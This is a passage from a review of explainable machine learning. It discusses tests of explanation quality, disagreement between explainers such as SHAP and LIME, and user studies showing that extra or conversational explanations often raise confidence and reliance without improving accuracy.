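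| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 2t² + t − 1/3 | 79% |

Partial dependence leaves out the interaction, so it misses a variance of 4/45 and reproduces 15/19 of the total variance. LIME's slopes count the interaction twice, which produces an equally large error on these data.

The perfect scores apply only to instances with x1 = x2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the model returns −2, but the accumulated-local curves add up to a prediction of 0. The partial-dependence curves give −2/3, which is closer.

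The test also can't check how an explanation divides the credit between correlated features, because only the sum of their curves affects the score. A flat line for x1 and the curve z² + z − 1/3 for x2 would also score 100% here, and so would the same two curves swapped.

Because the test adds up one curve per feature, interactions limit how high the score can go. If x1 and x2 were independent, no set of single-feature curves could reproduce more than 75% of the variance of f. The missing 25% would be due to the model itself, so it would be no reason to prefer a different explainer. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that showing interactions cannot raise an explanation's score on their test. Curves for pairs of features would help, but someone would have to choose the pairs.

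Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with the true outcomes. On the classification data sets, the original models had an average AUC of 0.917, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895. They take this as support for using black boxes with explanations. But an additive spline model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900, and its curves describe it exactly. Whether the extra 0.017 justifies a black box depends on the application, which is close to Rudin's argument.

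### Testing the quality measures

Researchers have proposed many other measures of an explanation's quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, along with their own, by adding noise to an explanation's curves or shuffling the curves' values. A good measure should rate the original as better than the damaged version, and a random choice would be right half the time.

| Measure | What it rewards | Right choices |
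| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | Shares that match the change in prediction when several features move to their averages | 98% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Curves that add up to the model's predictions | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely change when the instance changes slightly | 96% |
| Infidelity | Shares that match the effect of small random changes to the instance | 74% |
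| Sparseness | Credit concentrated on a few features | 35% |
| Complexity | Low spread of credit across features | 32% |

Infidelity usually detected noise, but it gave shuffled curves better scores than the originals about two-thirds of the time. Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged version a better score in most cases, because noise tends to inflate a few features. These two scores may still help judge whether an explanation is easy to read, but a better score is no evidence that it is correct.

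Max-sensitivity probably did well because noise makes curves jagged. An explanation that gave every instance the same shares would be perfectly stable, however wrong it was. Selbæk and Hammer also point out that a test that damages curves may favour measures based on curves, including theirs.

### When explainers disagree

Without a trusted measure of quality, people often compare several explainers and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. To judge agreement, they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

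Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four in the table below consider only the top k features, ranked by the absolute size of their shares. For the running example at (1, 1), the table compares the Shapley values of 1/3 and 4/3 with the break-down shares for each order of the features, using k = 2:

| Measure | Definition | x1 first (−1/3, 2) | x2 first (1, 2/3) |
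| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Fraction of top features in common | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Fraction in common and in the same position | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Fraction in common and with the same sign | 1/2 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction that match in both position and sign | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs in the same order | 1 | 0 |

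Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that are not model-agnostic because they use the model's gradients. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but the data have only seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so high agreement on the top five means little.

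Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features, and similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression. But when LIME and KernelSHAP explained the same regions of each image, they agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP most often, in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. They commonly based their choices on the theory behind a method, how recent it was, or how well its explanation matched their intuition. The paper is widely quoted as finding that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

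According to a more recent paper, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, the same way of removing features and the same distribution of artificial cases. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and define features in the same way. Different results from repeated runs of one method are a separate problem and a clearer sign that something is wrong.

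*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows why both checks matter. It kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age ranges. In all six conditions, the share KernelSHAP gave to age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its random variation. LIME's change was larger than its random variation in only two conditions, but this doesn't make LIME more robust, because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's.

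Between 45% and 94% of instances had a large change in their SHAP shares while the predicted class stayed the same. Such a change can be correct, because a predicted probability can change a good deal without crossing the threshold between two classes, and the shares have to add up to the new gap from the baseline.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explainers agree more, with an adjustable weight on agreement. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the methods miss the same things. In the running example, partial dependence and LIME with a very wide neighbourhood both indicate that x1 has no effect, which is misleading.

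## Do people understand a model better with several explanations?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Baniecki and colleagues tested whether several complementary explanations help people more than a single explanation does. They asked 30 people to check a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients hospitalised with COVID-19.

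The model was a random forest trained on 390 patients at a Polish hospital, 18% of whom developed the injury. Its 12 features were two blood measurements, five chronic diseases and five symptoms. Participants took the role of a developer auditing the model before deployment. For each of 12 patients, they judged whether the predicted class was right, on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" that included "I don't know". The model was wrong about six of the 12.

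Participants answered three times for each patient, with more explanations on each screen:

| Screen | Added explanations | Correct answers | Definite answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Break-down attribution | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| 2 | Ceteris-paribus profile for the feature with the largest break-down share | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 | Shapley values and a second ceteris-paribus profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

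A definite answer is "definitely yes" or "definitely no", whether or not it is correct. Participants could also look at permutation importance and two partial-dependence profiles at any time, so they had access to more than one explanation even on the first screen.

### Where the gain came from

Accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points in total, and 11.4 of these came at the second screen. That screen improved accuracy for eight of the 12 patients and reduced it for one. The third screen improved it for five and reduced it for three.

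Baniecki and colleagues report significance tests only for the change from the first screen to the third (p = 0.002 in a t-test over the 12 patients). For the third screen alone, the average gain in their figures is 2.2 points with a standard deviation of 10.9, which could easily be chance. The gain is likely small in part because Shapley values mostly repeat what a break-down plot shows, while a ceteris-paribus profile adds something new. The study therefore supports adding the first profile much more strongly than adding everything else.

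Part of the gain came from people who stopped answering "I don't know", which counted as incorrect. These answers fell from 12.8% to 5.2%, while wrong answers fell from 35% to 29%. If we count each "I don't know" as half right, the average result of a coin flip, accuracy rises from 58.6% to 68.4%, or about 10 points.

Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. No group looked at the same patients again without new explanations, so we cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look. Everyone also saw the explanations in the same order, so the ceteris-paribus profile may have helped because it was the better explanation for this task or because it came second.

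### Who took part, and what they had to do

The choice of patients probably favoured the explanations. Three experts in explainable machine learning first judged 24 patients using all the explanations, and the study kept the 12 on whom they agreed most. The explanations might have been harder to interpret for typical patients.

Wrong predictions were also much more common in the study than in practice. The model's reported accuracy is 89.6%, so someone who accepted every prediction for the hospital's patients would be right more often than the participants were. The 65.8% figure is useful for comparing screens, but it is not an estimate of how well a real auditor would do.

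Baniecki and colleagues wanted machine-learning experts rather than laypeople as participants. But of the 31 people who completed the questionnaire, 17 were third-year undergraduates, and ten rated their experience with explainable machine learning at one of the two lowest points on a six-point scale. The analysis left out one of the 31, who had answered "I don't know" every time. They suggest repeating the study with physicians, who might use medical knowledge to spot implausible predictions.

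The task tests understanding of the model indirectly, because an explanation can show exactly how the forest arrived at a risk of 60% without revealing whether the patient became ill. Asking people to predict the model's output for a new patient would test their understanding more directly.

Participants also didn't use the interactive tool. They saw fixed screens in a questionnaire, so the study is evidence about showing people more explanations, but not about letting them choose what to look at next.

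### More confident, but not always more accurate

The averages don't show the large differences between patients. For patient 12, 3 of the 30 participants were right at the first screen, 16 at the second and 10 at the third, so the last explanations misled some people who had already found the correct answer.

For patient 8, the second screen raised the number of definite answers from six to 13, but only two people had the right answer, so at least 11 participants gave a definite answer that was wrong. Baniecki and colleagues count higher confidence as a benefit, but confidence in a wrong answer could be harmful in an audit.

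Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. When asked what had influenced them most, they chose the explanations added at the third screen in 35.3% of cases, more often than any other option, although those explanations barely changed their accuracy.

Of the 21 people who commented on possible problems, 15 mentioned the additional analysis and the risk of overload, and seven worried about losing sight of the most important factors. But 18 of the 19 who commented on advantages liked having more information.

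### Earlier warnings

Researchers had already found that explanations can make people overconfident. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists used the SHAP package and a tool for generalised additive models, through interviews, observation of 11 data scientists at work and a survey of 197. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the study found that data scientists tended to misuse such explanations and rely on them too much, so technical training is evidently not enough to prevent this.

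Transparency can also make errors harder to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People could predict the output of a visible model with few features more accurately. But they were no better at following its advice when it would help, and seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

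In 2021, Jesus and others reported more encouraging results from a study of fraud detection. As Baniecki and colleagues describe it, participants first saw the data, then the model's prediction as well, and finally an explanation. The explanations improved accuracy at the last step, but this doesn't show whether people did better with the model and its explanation than with the data alone.

### Newer experiments

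*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared one kind of explanation with a mixture of two. Its 340 participants predicted the output of a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. One group saw the weights of a linear model that imitated the network, another saw the rules of a decision tree, and a third saw one or the other at random. Each person made 40 predictions, some with an explanation on screen and some without.

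Rules helped while people could see them. With the rules on screen, accuracy was 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, and without them it was 63.9% for both. Weights seemed easier to remember, because people who had learned from them reached 72.3% for wine without seeing them. But with an explanation on screen, weights did worse than rules for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear.

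In the mixed group, accuracy did not differ significantly with or without an explanation on screen. Participants may have remembered what they had learned, or the explanations may have helped little. They never saw both kinds of explanation at once, so the result does not rule out a benefit from showing the two together.

In a second task, people tried to change the network's prediction by changing one feature. For wine, those who had seen weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those who had seen rules only 26.8%. An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may therefore be much less useful for working out how to change it.

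How explanations are presented may matter less than their type, although the evidence is limited. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people partial dependence, permutation importance and KernelSHAP, either one after another or all together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with ten people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. At least 80% of participants completed each task, and they had the most trouble with KernelSHAP. Everyone received all three explanations, so the study did not compare several explanations with one, and it did not test how well participants understood the model.

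Other studies also rely on self-reports. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that produces several types of explanation. More than 90% of its 20 users responded positively to questions about trust and curiosity, but this figure includes neutral answers. In a loan-decision experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people understood counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, less well than feature-based ones.

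*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied 213 people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. Explanations did not increase their overall workload, and they reduced reported mental demand. When the explanations were rules, for example, mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale. The study compared a baseline phase with a phase that included explanations, so practice may account for some of the change.

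Reviews of the wider literature find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes that explanations affect people's judgement in different ways and can even reduce their objective performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones.

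The results may be mixed partly because explanations help only when they tell people something they could not easily work out themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments with text. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations added little to what people already knew. If this also holds for tabular data, the content of an additional explanation should matter more than the number of explanations.

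### Asking questions instead of choosing plots

A conversational system lets people ask a question in ordinary language and chooses an explainer for them. An early example is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language. For example, the query may select patients over 30 and then rank the features that matter for their predictions.
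2. A program runs the query on the data and the model, using an explainer if necessary.
3. The program inserts the results into a prewritten answer, which prevents the language model from inventing numbers.

Unlike the IEMA grammar, TalkToModel's grammar defines what a single query may contain. Slack and colleagues found that it could express 30 of 31 typical questions about AI systems. Users can also ask follow-up questions, because a query can refer to the previous one.

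To produce an attribution, the system compares KernelSHAP with LIME at four neighbourhood widths. It makes small random changes to each method's top-ranked features and selects the method whose features move the prediction most. This spares users a difficult choice, but the score depends only on how the method ranks the features by size, so an attribution with every sign reversed would score the same.

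The translation step can also fail. On three sets of test questions, the best language model produced exactly the right query for 64%, 66% and 77% of the questions. For kinds of query not in its training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. A wrong query can still be valid, and the user then gets a correct answer to a question they didn't ask.

Even so, people in one study answered more questions correctly, and faster, with TalkToModel than with a dashboard. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard. With unanswered questions counted as incorrect, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The professionals got 94% right with TalkToModel and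 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

These questions tested whether people could find information. One asked whether glucose was more important than age for a particular prediction. Many of the dashboard errors came from two questions that required users to open the right tab, select the right patient and sort the features. TalkToModel makes such facts easier to find, but this experiment did not test whether people then make better decisions.

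### When explanations persuade people too much

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did test decisions. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of the ten. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use five explainers: partial dependence, SHAP, counterfactuals, a what-if tool and a decision tree. Depending on their group, they used these through a dashboard, a chat with preset questions, a similar chat that also commented on the features they had relied on, or a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

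| | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chat | Chat with feedback | GPT-4 agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time for the study, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

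The differences in accuracy are not significant, and every group was less accurate on average than someone who always followed the model would have been. Explanations made people more willing to accept the model's advice, including when it was wrong. The model made only three mistakes, so the third row is based on few decisions per person, but the drop from 57% is large and significant for all four groups with explanations.

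The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that chatting improved understanding compared with the dashboard. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two preset chats. People who used the GPT-4 agent did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the features with the largest SHAP values. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

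GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a newer agent might choose and describe explanations better, but better writing alone may not solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on correct ones. The paper notes that this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, in which adding explanations based on features or rules often helped no more than showing the prediction alone.

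All these experiments with advice compared explanations with no explanations. They show that a set of explainers can encourage over-reliance, but they did not test whether five are worse than one.

### Checking what the language model writes

A language model can also misreport a correct attribution. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) report in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* that an audit by Pratama and Tseng found credit-scoring explanations that reversed the signs of the attributions they were supposed to describe, even with carefully written prompts.

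Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to give both an estimate and its explanation. The explanation starts from the average estimate and adds contributions from accumulated local effects. In their example, a student's 31% chance of going to college is the average of 23%, plus 9 points for strong mathematics results, minus 2 for low family income, plus 1 that the listed features don't explain. The text must state this remainder, which makes the arithmetic easier to check.

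They then compared each text with the numbers it was based on. In an application to the benefits of advanced mathematics courses, 98.8% of the texts passed this check and none contained invented figures. But in simulations, the quality of the writing was unrelated to the quality of the underlying estimate. When the original model was wrong, the language model repeated that model's errors just as fluently.
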